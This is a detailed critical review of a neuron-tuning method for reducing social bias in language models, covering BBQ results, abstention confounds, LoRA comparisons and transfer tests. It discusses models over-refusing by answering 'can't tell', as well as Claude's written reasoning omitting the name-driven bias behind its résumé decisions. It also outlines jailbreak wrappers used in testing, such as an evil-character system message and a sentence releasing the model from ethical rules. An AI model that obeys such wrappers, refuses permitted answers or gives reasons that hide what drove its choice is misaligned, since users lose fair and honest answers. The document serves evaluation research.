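By Zhang and colleagues' count, the selected neurons make up less than 2% of the model's parameters. They are concentrated in the query and value matrices of later layers. In the earlier version of the work, the last layer contained about 14% of the selected neurons in Llama-3-8B and 17% in Mistral-7B, compared with the roughly 3% expected if they were spread evenly over 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects how models build increasingly abstract meaning from layer to layer.

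The measure itself may explain part of the late-layer pattern. Vectors inside a transformer usually grow longer from layer to layer, and the response is a plain distance that does not correct for this. A late neuron can therefore have larger responses, and larger gaps between groups of responses, than an early neuron with the same relative influence. An easy check would be to divide each response by the length of the layer's output and see how much of the pattern remains. Query neurons also make up two-thirds of the candidates in Llama-3-8B, so even a random selection would consist mostly of query neurons. The concentration in the value matrices is more informative, since they contain only a sixth of the candidates.

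Zhang and colleagues also found that deactivating the neurons selected with questions about any one social category impaired the model's answers in the other five, sometimes more than in the original category. Deactivating one category's neurons could greatly impair answers in a second category, while deactivating the second category's neurons impaired answers in the first much less.

This counts against the idea that a model has a separate mechanism for each stereotype, since these neurons are useful for questions about both age and nationality. The asymmetry is harder to interpret because the search chose a cut-off for each category separately. If the best cut-off was 3% for one category and 0.2% for another, the first selection contains fifteen times as many neurons and will probably do more damage across all categories. Without comparing selections of equal size, we can infer little from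 the asymmetry about how stereotypes relate to each other inside the model.

### Resisting stereotypes or answering "can't tell"?

Abstention could be a simpler explanation of what all the categories have in common. When Zhang and colleagues compare the model's successes with its failures, they are also comparing questions on which it abstained with questions on which it chose a person. The method could therefore select neurons that help the model abstain whenever the text doesn't contain the answer, whether or not the question involves a social group.

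*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of whether models abstain when a question has no good answer, already uses BBQ in this way. It treats BBQ's ambiguous questions as cases where a model should abstain and the disambiguated ones as cases where it should answer. There is also evidence that choosing "unknown" can be a general habit. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment on questions that models had declined to answer when "Unknown" was an option. Without that option, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They often had some idea of the answer but had abstained because the option was there. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always said the question was unanswerable.

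The abstention account explains the deactivation results well. It predicts scores far below chance on ambiguous questions, because a model that can no longer abstain will always name someone, and transfer between all six categories, because "can't tell" is the right answer in each. It also fits the result of deactivating neurons chosen by the norm of their weights, without any information about bias. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.40 to 21.04, which suggests that abstention is easy to disrupt. A narrower version, in which the neurons only promote one phrase, is less likely because, according to *DeCAP* (2025), BBQ has ten wordings of the "can't tell" answer, including "Not enough info" and "Undetermined".

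The neurons may still have something to do with stereotypes, since a model could resist stereotypes by abstaining, with the same neurons serving both purposes. But training should have different effects depending on whether the neurons serve abstention or resistance to stereotypes more generally. If they serve abstention, strengthening them should make a model answer "can't tell" more often. That would help on ambiguous BBQ but do little for a hiring recommendation or a short story, where abstaining is not an option.

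To tell the accounts apart, researchers could look at which person the model names when it names one. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) shows that this is separate from how often the model names anyone. On 570 ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, six models named a person between 0% and 61% of the time. Two of them had nearly the same BBQ bias score, 0.05 and 0.02, but when they named a person, one chose the stereotyped person 81% of the time and the other 59%. The scores were close because both models rarely named anyone, and the bias score multiplies the lean toward the stereotyped person by the error rate.

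Deactivation has the opposite effect. The model almost always commits to an answer, so the score depends almost entirely on the lean. Llama-3-8B failed to answer "can't tell" on 97.7% of the questions. If 60% of its answers named the stereotyped person, the bias score would be about 0.20, and if 95% did, about 0.88. An even split would bring the score to zero, but that is improbable. In the eight other BBQ categories examined in *When the Top Answer Decides*, every model with at least ten committed answers in a category leaned towards the stereotyped person. The deactivated models probably lean the same way, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how far, or whether deactivation strengthened the lean.

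The most direct way to test whether the neurons restrain stereotypes or only help the model abstain is to remove the "can't tell" option. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this with BBQ, keeping the ambiguous texts but offering only the two people as answers, so that any consistent preference reveals a bias. One could run such a test before and after deactivating the neurons. The model should choose the stereotyped person more often afterwards if the neurons restrain stereotypes, and about as often if they only help it abstain. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a less intrusive version, which keeps all the options and calculates how often a model picks the non-stereotyped person among its answers other than "unknown".

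A converse test would use unanswerable questions unrelated to social groups, such as "Tom and a friend each bought a lamp. Whose lamp was cheaper?" If deactivating the neurons also stops the model from answering "can't tell" here, they support abstention in general. The MMLU and ARC questions that Zhang and colleagues use to measure general ability can't test for this, because they all have answers and a model is never penalized for failing to abstain.

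### What the disambiguated questions can rule out

Zhang and colleagues use BBQ's disambiguated questions to check for over-refusal. In their example, Daniel gets every maths question in a job interview wrong while Susan does brilliantly, so "Susan" is the right answer when the model is asked who is good at maths.

High accuracy on these questions by a model with deactivated neurons would rule out a general failure to read the text or follow the format, but it would not show which of the two accounts is correct. A model that has lost only its ability to abstain can still answer "Susan" because the answer is in the text. A model that has lost its resistance to stereotypes may also answer "Susan" if the stated facts are clear enough to outweigh the stereotype. Both could score close to 100% on these questions while failing almost every ambiguous one.

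A more informative test would score questions whose facts contradict the stereotype, as with Susan, separately from questions whose facts agree with it. If deactivating the neurons lowered accuracy mainly on the first group, that would be evidence that they had been suppressing stereotyped answers, since a weaker tendency to abstain should affect both groups equally. Finding no such difference would be less conclusive, because explicit facts might keep the model accurate whichever role the neurons play.

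The same questions are a better check on a model after training, because a model that over-refuses by answering "can't tell" to everything would score badly. But a model could still score well if it had learned only to recognize when a BBQ text lacks the necessary facts and would rely on the same stereotypes as before when forced to choose.

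## I-CAN-Debias: tuning those neurons and testing general ability

Zhang and colleagues then trained the neurons they had identified as important for unbiased answers. In an earlier version of their paper, they had simply scaled up the neurons' weights, with only marginal gains. The October 2026 version uses I-CAN-Tune, which fine-tunes the selected columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V and freezes everything else.

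### Training on matched pairs

The training set consists of BBQ questions from the same six categories, half ambiguous and half disambiguated. Each ambiguous text also appears with the facts that settle the question. Training goes through the whole set once and updates the weights after every 32 questions. The six categories contain 8,214 ambiguous questions. If the test set contains a fifth of each category, as it does for sexual orientation, training used at most about 13,100 questions and 410 updates, which is very little for fine-tuning.

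In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues left out the disambiguated half, and the models began to over-refuse, though they give no figures. This happens because a model trained only on ambiguous questions can get every question right by answering "can't tell" without reading the text.

With matched pairs, the same habit is wrong half the time. In the interview example, "Who is good at maths?" appears once with no information about how Daniel and Susan did and once with a statement that Daniel got everything wrong. The names and the question are the same in both, so the model can only lower its loss by using the added facts.

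A disambiguated text is always longer than its ambiguous partner, so a model could still learn to answer "can't tell" to short texts and to look for a person in long ones. It would do well on BBQ but badly on long texts that leave the question open. Adding a few irrelevant sentences to the ambiguous test questions would show whether the model had learned this shortcut.

### How much of the model changes

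Each selected neuron is a column of 4,096 weights, so dividing the number of trained weights by 4,096 gives the number of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 5.67 million trained weights correspond to about 1,384 neurons. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) give 196,608 candidate neurons for that model. *HHR* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, lists the same attention dimensions for Mistral-7B in a configuration table.

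| Model | Trained weights | Neurons | Share of candidates | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.18 million | 2,974 | 1.5% | 0.17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.67 million | 1,384 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.68 million | 1,387 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the self-debiasing neurons as less than 2% of the model's parameters. That is true of the neurons they trained, but 2% of Llama-3-8B would be 160 million weights, 28 times as many as they trained. They may have meant less than 2% of the candidates, which fits much better.

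Their LoRA comparison, which they call BBQLLM, uses the same training questions and trains 41.94 million numbers in each model. A rank of 16 on all seven matrices in every layer gives exactly this count for Llama-3-8B:

16 × 81,920 × 32 = 41,943,040

Here 81,920 is the total number of rows and columns in one layer's seven matrices, and 32 is the number of layers, so LoRA probably adjusted the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention ones. On average, I-CAN-Tune trains 81.3% fewer parameters than LoRA, but the difference in how many of the model's weights change is much larger. Once its updates are merged into the model, LoRA on all seven matrices changes about 7 billion weights, while I-CAN-Tune changes 5 to 13 million.

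### Results on BBQ

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained neurons chosen by three of the other selectors from the deactivation experiment. They also tried reprompting, in which they asked the model again with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, without any training. The "general" score averages four tests: the two ARC sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

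| Method | Mistral-7B: BBQ | General | Llama-3-8B: BBQ | General | Llama-3.1-8B: BBQ | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.87 | 69.63 | 66.57 | 71.97 | 76.40 | 75.17 |
| Reprompting | 73.28 | 69.55 | 90.29 | 75.54 | 87.98 | 78.41 |
| Tuning, largest norm | 97.87 | 70.04 | 97.06 | 72.49 | 97.94 | 76.04 |
| Tuning, largest response | 92.38 | 69.37 | 94.75 | 71.69 | 94.37 | 74.49 |
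| Tuning, largest difference | 97.93 | 69.48 | 95.40 | 70.82 | 97.63 | 74.82 |
| LoRA | 98.09 | 69.76 | 96.64 | 72.72 | 97.13 | 75.01 |
| I-CAN-Tune | 97.19 | 70.05 | 97.41 | 73.22 | 98.20 | 75.40 |

I-CAN-Tune removed at least 90% of the original errors in every model. LoRA did the same in Mistral-7B and came close in the other two. With about 1,640 test questions, a score near 97% has a margin of error of roughly one point either way, and most of the gaps between LoRA, I-CAN-Tune and the largest-norm neurons fall within it. Nearly any method that trains on BBQ questions seems to do very well on other BBQ questions.

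Shared templates may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues do not say that they kept whole templates out of training, so the test set may contain close variants of the training questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Bias Scores* by splitting BBQ by template instead of by individual question.

More seriously, the BBQ column appears to cover only ambiguous questions. The original models' scores match, to two decimals, those in the deactivation experiment, which used only the ambiguous half. If so, a model that always answered "can't tell" would beat every method in the table. Zhang and colleagues added disambiguated questions to the training set to guard against this, but they report no accuracy on such questions after training.

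Experiments with other methods show that results on the ambiguous questions can be misleading by themselves. Li and colleagues tested activation steering, which removes a chosen direction from a model's internal vectors while it runs. In six BBQ categories, steering switched the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where that is right, and on 20.8% of disambiguated ones, where it is wrong. Steering had made the model less likely to answer, by about the same amount whether or not the text contained the answer. The effect varied by model, and steering hardly changed how often Llama-3.2-3B answered.

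Prompts can also make a model answer less often. When Li and colleagues added a one-line prompt to BBQ's questions about age, the share of stereotyped answers fell by 11.3 percentage points. They calculated that 6.7 of those points came from the model choosing "unknown" more often and 4.6 from a weaker preference for the stereotype. Reprompting may have had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 66.57 to 90.29, but we can't tell from the table whether the model also began to over-refuse on disambiguated questions.

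I-CAN-Tune is less prone to the problem because its training penalizes unnecessary "can't tell" answers, so it probably does not over-refuse much on BBQ. This is a guess based on the design of the training set, and one more column of results would have tested it.

### General ability compared with LoRA

I-CAN-Tune raised the general score in all three models, by 0.42 points in Mistral-7B, 1.25 in Llama-3-8B and 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. On these tests, the fairness training caused no visible loss of general ability.

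LoRA also did almost no harm to general ability. Its general scores were 0.13 and 0.75 points above the original in the first two models and 0.16 below it in the third. I-CAN-Tune scored 0.29, 0.50 and 0.39 points higher than LoRA. If the four tests count equally in the average, 13 more correct answers on TruthfulQA would account for the whole lead in Llama-3.1-8B.

Reprompting suggests that such differences mean little. It changes no weights, so it can't have added or removed any knowledge, yet it raised the general score by 3.57 points in Llama-3-8B and 3.24 in Llama-3.1-8B, several times the gap between LoRA and I-CAN-Tune. The scoring may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues allowed only three new tokens for a multiple-choice answer, so a model that begins with "The correct answer is" is cut off before it reaches the letter. A second prompt could make a model answer more directly,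 and so could training on thousands of multiple-choice questions. The small gains after tuning may therefore come from models giving the letter sooner.

If LoRA changed most of the network's weights and lost almost no general ability, then freezing nearly all the weights was not necessary to prevent forgetting here. The experiment supports the weaker claim that neuron tuning can match LoRA on BBQ and on these general tests while training far fewer parameters.

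The two methods also had different learning rates, 0.0001 for the neurons and 0.00002 for LoRA. These are hard to compare, because LoRA's rate applies to the thin matrices B and A, and the change in the model's own weights depends on their product. A lower rate usually means less forgetting, so LoRA may have benefited from its setting, but a different rate might have improved its scores on both measures. Zhang and colleagues report one rate for each method, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

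### Does the selection protect general ability?

The other selectors are a better test of whether it matters which neurons are tuned. Choosing the columns with the largest norm uses no information about bias, yet it did as well as the CAN-Score on both measures. Averaged over the three models, it scored 97.62 on BBQ and 72.86 on the general tests, against 97.60 and 72.89 for I-CAN-Tune. Under jailbreaks, however, I-CAN-Tune scored higher in every model.

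These results also bear on the hope that training neurons with few other uses will leave other abilities unharmed. The deactivation experiment measured how much each set of neurons matters for other tasks, so one can compare that figure with what happened when the same selectors supplied the neurons for training:

| Selector | Average loss on other tasks after deactivation | Average change in general score after tuning |
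|---|---|---|
| Largest response | 31.1% | −0.41 points |
| CAN-Score | 32.7% | +0.63 points |
| Largest difference | 41.9% | −0.55 points |
| Largest norm | 45.2% | +0.60 points |

There is no clear relation between the columns. Deactivating the largest-norm neurons did the most damage to other tasks, but training them did none. This is weak evidence, because there are only four selectors and the changes in the last column are small. It does suggest that a neuron's importance for other tasks is a poor guide to whether training it will harm them, perhaps because deactivation removes a neuron's contribution completely, while a few hundred training steps may leave most of it in place.

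The selectors trained different numbers of weights, which makes their results harder to compare. In Llama-3-8B, the largest-response selector trained 2.82 million weights, I-CAN-Tune 5.67 million and the largest-norm selector 10.33 million. The largest-response neurons could have scored worse on BBQ because there were fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues also did not train randomly chosen neurons, which would have been the most useful comparison, although they had used random neurons in the deactivation experiment.

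### Full fine-tuning

The main argument for training so few neurons is that full fine-tuning damages general ability. The only evidence for this in I-CAN-Debias is a footnote, where Zhang and colleagues write that full fine-tuning reached nearly 100% on BBQ but reduced general performance to about 30%, so they used LoRA as the comparison.

A fall from about 70% to 30% would leave the model barely above chance, since random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions. Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting to BBQ. If the near-perfect BBQ score comes from held-out questions, the model did more than memorise its training examples, and over-specialisation is a better description. It may have learned to treat every question as a BBQ question. For example, BBQ questions only have options A, B and C, so a model trained on nothing else might stop choosing D. Counting how often it chose each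 letter on MMLU would be a quick way to check whether it had lost knowledge or had learned to favour certain letters.

The footnote leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the result, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and which of the three models it describes. If the full run used the same learning rate as neuron tuning, 0.0001, it applied that rate to some 8 billion weights instead of a few million, and a collapse would not be surprising. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that full fine-tuning runs with similar gains on a new task can differ greatly in forgetting, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried a range of learning rates in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* and found that full fine-tuning then caused less forgetting than LoRA for the same amount of learning.

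A fair comparison would require training each method at several learning rates and comparing runs that had learned the same amount. For example, among runs that reach 95% on both halves of BBQ, one could check which method's best run keeps the highest general score. Full fine-tuning might still lose, but I-CAN-Debias does not show whether it fails at this task or only failed at one setting.

Repeated runs are also missing for every method. Training the same model twice with the questions in a different order usually gives slightly different scores, and the general scores of LoRA and I-CAN-Tune are close enough for this variation to matter. Joshi and colleagues average their main comparisons over three runs.

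### What the general tests miss

The general score may also miss some forgetting. ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice exams, and Zhang and colleagues score TruthfulQA by exact match. None of these tests requires the model to write a paragraph, work through a calculation or produce a program.

Fine-tuning seems to damage first the abilities that require a model to generate an answer. Joshi and colleagues tracked nine kinds of ability while they trained Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks. Most of the loss was in writing code, solving mathematics problems, following detailed instructions and responding safely to harmful prompts. Scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and two other tests with fixed options stayed comparatively stable, even in runs where the other abilities collapsed.

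So the average over ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA would probably stay stable in a model that has forgotten little, but also in one that has become noticeably worse at writing code. The same is true for LoRA, whose good scores come from the same tests. The two methods could well differ in the quality of the answers they generate, and either could be better. The 30% in the footnote also looks more extreme given this, because full fine-tuning apparently did serious damage even to the scores that usually drop least.

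GSM8K would have been easy to add, and it requires the model to produce its own answer to each problem. Testing the model on ordinary requests, such as summarising an article or writing a short program, would reflect what users would notice even better.

### Limits that Zhang and colleagues state

Zhang and colleagues point out that they tested only dense models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. Many larger models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. It is unknown whether the method works on mixtures of experts, on much larger models or on models trained to reason at length before answering.

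They also note that their search deactivates one neuron at a time and so can miss neurons that work together. If either of two neurons is enough to do the same job, deactivating one changes little, so the search may miss both even though deactivating the pair would change the answer. Training then updates all the selected neurons at once, although each was scored individually.

Their tests are fixed sets of questions and don't include long tasks in which a model acts step by step and small biases could add up. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other languages and cultures or to people who belong to several of the groups at once, and that the same techniques could be used to weaken a model's safeguards. They do not claim to have removed bias from these models, and they ask for continued auditing of any model tuned this way.

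## I-CAN-Debias: results under jailbreaks, free-form questions and implicit bias

A model trained on BBQ questions ought to do well on other BBQ questions. To find out whether I-CAN-Tune also makes a model fairer elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues gave the tuned models three more tests. Some of these are much closer to the training data than others:

- Jailbroken BBQ places held-out BBQ questions inside text meant to make the model drop its restrictions. The questions and answer options are of the same kind as in training.
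- ImBias asks the model whether it agrees with a biased statement. The task is new, but the subject matter is close to BBQ and the model still only has to take a position.
- SALAD asks questions without answer options. The model writes its own answer and a second model judges it.

The benefit of training shrinks in the same order. Averaged over the three models, I-CAN-Tune removed 92% of the original errors on plain BBQ, 85% on jailbroken BBQ, 34% on ImBias and 9% on SALAD. LoRA removed 91%, 83% and 24% on the first three but increased errors on SALAD by 46%. The reduction in errors is a fairer measure than points gained here, because the original models already averaged about 94% on SALAD and had few points to gain.

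### BBQ questions inside a jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of wrapper. The first changes the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so that the model has to play an evil character. The second precedes the question with a sentence that releases the model from ethical rules about equality. The third adds 100 random tokens before the question, in the hope that the model will pay less attention to what follows. The scores below are averages over all three.

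| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.92 | 34.53 | 49.14 |
| Reprompting | 39.48 | 75.98 | 77.23 |
| Tuning, largest norm | 84.35 | 87.57 | 87.82 |
| Tuning, largest response | 78.19 | 60.90 | 73.53 |
| Tuning, largest difference | 86.62 | 67.54 | 83.23 |
| LoRA | 91.49 | 89.49 | 90.74 |
| I-CAN-Tune | 93.83 | 92.29 | 88.51 |

The wrappers lowered the original models' scores by 24 to 32 points compared with plain BBQ. They lowered I-CAN-Tune's scores by 3 to 10 points and LoRA's by 6 or 7, so the fine-tuned models kept most of what they learned from BBQ despite the added text. I-CAN-Tune scored two to three points higher than LoRA in two models and about two points lower in the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither method has a reliable lead.

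In Llama-3-8B, the versions trained on different sets of neurons all scored between 94 and 98 on plain BBQ, but under the wrappers they ranged from 60.90 to 92.29. The sets differ in size, which could explain part of this, but in two cases the sizes nearly match. In Mistral-7B, I-CAN-Tune trained 12.18 million weights and the largest-norm selector trained 11.53 million, and I-CAN-Tune scored 9.5 points higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, I-CAN-Tune trained 5.68 million weights and the largest-difference selector trained 5.90 million, and I-CAN-Tune scored 5.3 points higher. These two results are the best sign in the experiment that the CAN-Score picks useful neurons.

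Over-refusal again complicates the interpretation. The examples Zhang and colleagues print for all three wrappers contain ambiguous questions. If all the test questions are ambiguous, the test does not penalise needless "can't tell" answers. Putting the same wrappers around disambiguated questions would show whether the tuned models still use the text to answer.

The original models' low scores are also hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B scored 34.53, about the score expected from guessing among three options. It may have followed stereotypes much more often under the first two wrappers, or the random tokens may have disrupted its answers. Separate scores for each wrapper, with a count of the stereotyped answers, would show which explanation is right.

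Finally, the test uses only three jailbreak wrappers, all chosen in advance. Someone who wanted a biased answer from a tuned model could try many wordings until one worked, and the score is weak evidence of how long that would take.

### Agreeing with biased statements

The ImBias test comes from *Evaluating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Wen, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which defines implicit bias as a harmful attitude towards a group expressed without openly harmful words, as in "Women get lower math scores than men". The model has to say whether it agrees with such a statement. The attack success rate is the share of responses that agree, and Zhang and colleagues report 100% minus that rate.

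| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.23 | 86.39 | 73.82 |
| Reprompting | 90.31 | 92.94 | 82.19 |
| Tuning, largest norm | 92.65 | 89.34 | 80.83 |
| LoRA | 93.21 | 89.49 | 80.62 |
| I-CAN-Tune | 93.47 | 91.81 | 82.80 |

I-CAN-Tune improved every model, by 2.2, 5.4 and 9.0 points. It also beat LoRA in every model, by only 0.3 points in Mistral-7B and by a little over two in the others. This is moderate evidence that the training did more than teach the models to recognise BBQ's format, since no BBQ question requires a model to agree or disagree.

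Two features of the test weaken this evidence. Declining to take a side doesn't count as agreement, so a model that abstains more often scores better. The test's content may also overlap with the training data. According to *Evaluating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, the first version of the benchmark adapts statements from CBBQ, a Chinese counterpart of BBQ, and a larger version called BUMBLE adapts them from BBQ. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they used. If they used BUMBLE, the tuned models may have been trained on many of the same stereotypes.

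They also used only the easier part of the benchmark. They asked the model directly, added an instruction that relaxes its rules, or added both that instruction and a concrete situation. Wen and colleagues included these three settings as baselines for their own attacks, which hide the statement in a conversation, plant false beliefs or a false record of the model's earlier answers, or show the model biased examples to imitate. The attacks generally produced more agreement than the baselines, but there are no results for neuron-tuned models under any of these attacks.

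### Free-form questions

SALAD is short for *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a large safety benchmark with 66 categories of harmful question and at least 200 examples in each. Zhang and colleagues used the questions on "unfair representation". MD-Judge, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for the task, labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage of safe answers.

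| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.94 | 95.15 | 91.92 |
| Reprompting | 96.94 | 95.05 | 91.93 |
| Tuning, largest norm | 96.46 | 95.33 | 92.77 |
| LoRA | 93.70 | 90.88 | 90.62 |
| I-CAN-Tune | 96.98 | 95.10 | 92.44 |

I-CAN-Tune hardly changed these scores. They rose by one point for Mistral-7B and half a point for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 0.05 points for Llama-3-8B. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score near 95% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.4 points, so even the largest of these changes could be due to chance.

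LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers above the original level in all three models, from 4.1% to 6.3% in Mistral-7B, from 4.9% to 9.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 8.1% to 9.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase in Llama-3-8B is too large to put down to chance in a test of that size. Neuron tuning's advantage on free-form questions therefore came from avoiding the increases that LoRA caused.

That is still an advantage, and it may be the only sign of forgetting under LoRA in the experiment. LoRA's scores on the general tests held up, but the SALAD results fit the pattern Joshi and colleagues found, in which fine-tuning makes responses to harmful prompts less safe before it lowers scores on fixed-option tests.

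The choice of neurons seems to have mattered little. Tuning the largest-norm neurons gave the same average as I-CAN-Tune, 94.8, and the worst result for any set of neurons was only 0.7 points below the original. Neuron tuning may have protected the models because it trained far fewer weights than LoRA, or because it did not change the feed-forward layers, which LoRA probably did. The learning rates also differed. A LoRA run restricted to W_Q, W_K and W_V would show how much the feed-forward layers matter.

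The test also leaves little room for improvement. Li, Dong and colleagues note that modern models already answered ordinary harmful questions safely about 99% of the time on earlier benchmarks. They therefore built a harder set of 5,000 questions, rewritten with jailbreak methods and chosen because they drew unsafe answers from many models. Gemini answered only about 20% of them safely. Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary questions, so we don't know how a neuron-tuned model would do on the harder ones.

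The questions are also less free-form than the name suggests, because Zhang and colleagues cut each answer off after 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. The judge therefore rates a refusal or the first sentence of an answer, never a whole story or a full set of recommendations. A refusal contains nothing unsafe, so a model that refused everything would presumably score close to 100%. A model that described male and female job applicants in different terms could also pass, because the judge rates each answer separately and doesn't compare how the model treats different groups.

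Longer answers can be scored, though it is harder. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, tested for national stereotypes with 92 prompts, in 18 styles, that all ask for open-ended text. A judge model rated each text from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotyped). When people compared two texts and picked one as more stereotyped, the judge agreed with them 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no such check of MD-Judge on their own models' answers.

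Islam and colleagues tested a different way of changing a model internally. They trained a new token to stand for a country with a particular stereotype, used it to find the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that promote the stereotype, and switched those heads off. They report that this also reduced stereotypes they had not used in training. Changes inside a model can therefore carry over to open-ended text, though we can't tell from this whether neuron tuning does.

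### A fairness instruction instead of training

Reprompting takes the least work of the alternatives, since it only asks the model to answer again without relying on stereotypes. On the two Llama models, it is competitive with I-CAN-Tune outside BBQ. It has the best ImBias score for Llama-3-8B, comes within 0.6 points of I-CAN-Tune on Llama-3.1-8B, and gives almost the same SALAD scores. It also has the highest general scores on both models. On BBQ, it trails I-CAN-Tune by 7 points on Llama-3-8B and 10 on Llama-3.1-8B with plain questions, and by 16 and 11 points under jailbreaks.

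Reprompting failed on Mistral-7B. It added 2.4 points on plain BBQ, where training added 26, and it lowered the score under jailbreaks from 46.92 to 39.48. A developer would have to test the instruction on each model before relying on it. Reprompting also takes more time because the model must answer every question twice. I-CAN-Tune has neither drawback, and the comparison with reprompting supports it better than the comparison with LoRA does. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the two methods combined, although a developer could reprompt a tuned model.

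*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also provides independent evidence that fairness instructions can stop working in more realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name. In a plain version of the task, the four anti-bias instructions they tried brought the differences in interview rates close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions in place, differences of up to 12% appeared. In Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2% to 11%.

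The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. BBQ accuracy rewards a model for not answering from stereotypes, and none of the three transfer tests for I-CAN-Debias compares how a model treats otherwise identical people. A tuned model could therefore do well on all of these tests and still prefer one group of applicants to another, in either direction.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

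Their own remedy works inside the model while it runs. They find a direction u in the model's internal vectors that separates, say, Black from white candidates, by subtracting the average vector for one group from the average for the other. They rescale this difference to allow for entries that vary a lot, and give it a length of 1. They then adjust every internal vector v as follows:

new v = v − (v·u − b) u

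Here v·u measures how far v points along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 4 and 6, the edit would set v·u to 5 for every candidate, so this direction would no longer carry any information about race.

The edit kept the gaps below 2.5% in all the realistic versions and usually below 1%. Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.10 points for Mistral Small and 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B.

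This is good evidence that an internal change can keep working in settings where an instruction fails. It is weaker evidence for neuron tuning, because the edit removes information about race and gender, whereas I-CAN-Tune trains a model to answer certain questions correctly and leaves that information in place. Internal edits also don't always transfer to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase racial information that roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to prompts with a different template.

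### High BBQ scores with biased associations

I-CAN-Tune scored 97% to 98% on ambiguous BBQ questions, about the same as GPT-4. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98% of such questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two tests adapted from psychology.

In the first test, the model assigns one of two group labels to each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous" and "joyful", and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. In the second test, the model makes a decision about two people. It first writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who will lead workshops on weddings and on management, and then suggests who should lead each one. GPT-4 was more likely to give Ben the management workshop.

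Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models on average showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested and biased decisions for 19 of 21. The decision biases were smaller than the associations. Models declined to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never in the word tests.

One objection to the word test is that a model may link "science" with "boy" because those words often occur together in its training text, and knowing about a stereotype is different from acting on it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several studies that found human-like associations even in simple models that represent words by the other words that appear near them. The decision test largely avoids this objection because choosing who leads the management workshop has consequences.

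The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4's BBQ score came from its developer's general training, not from training on BBQ questions. The finding is still directly relevant to I-CAN-Debias, because it shows that a model can score 98% on ambiguous BBQ questions and still make stereotyped choices when a question requires choosing between two people. If anything, training on BBQ should make the score a less reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere.

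### Changes in format

Small changes in how a question is formatted can affect the result. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on BBQ questions in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed in how the options appeared (with letters, numbers, bullets or no marks, for example) and in whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. For the typical model and category, format accounted for 61% of the variation in the bias score on ambiguous questions and 55% on disambiguated ones.

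Those percentages are shares of the total variation, which was often modest. GLM 4.7 Flash's score on disambiguated questions about physical appearance ranged from −0.002 to 0.122, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference, but the ratio is large mainly because the smaller number is almost zero. Their finding that models changed places in the rankings is more troubling for anyone comparing debiasing methods that differ by a point or two.

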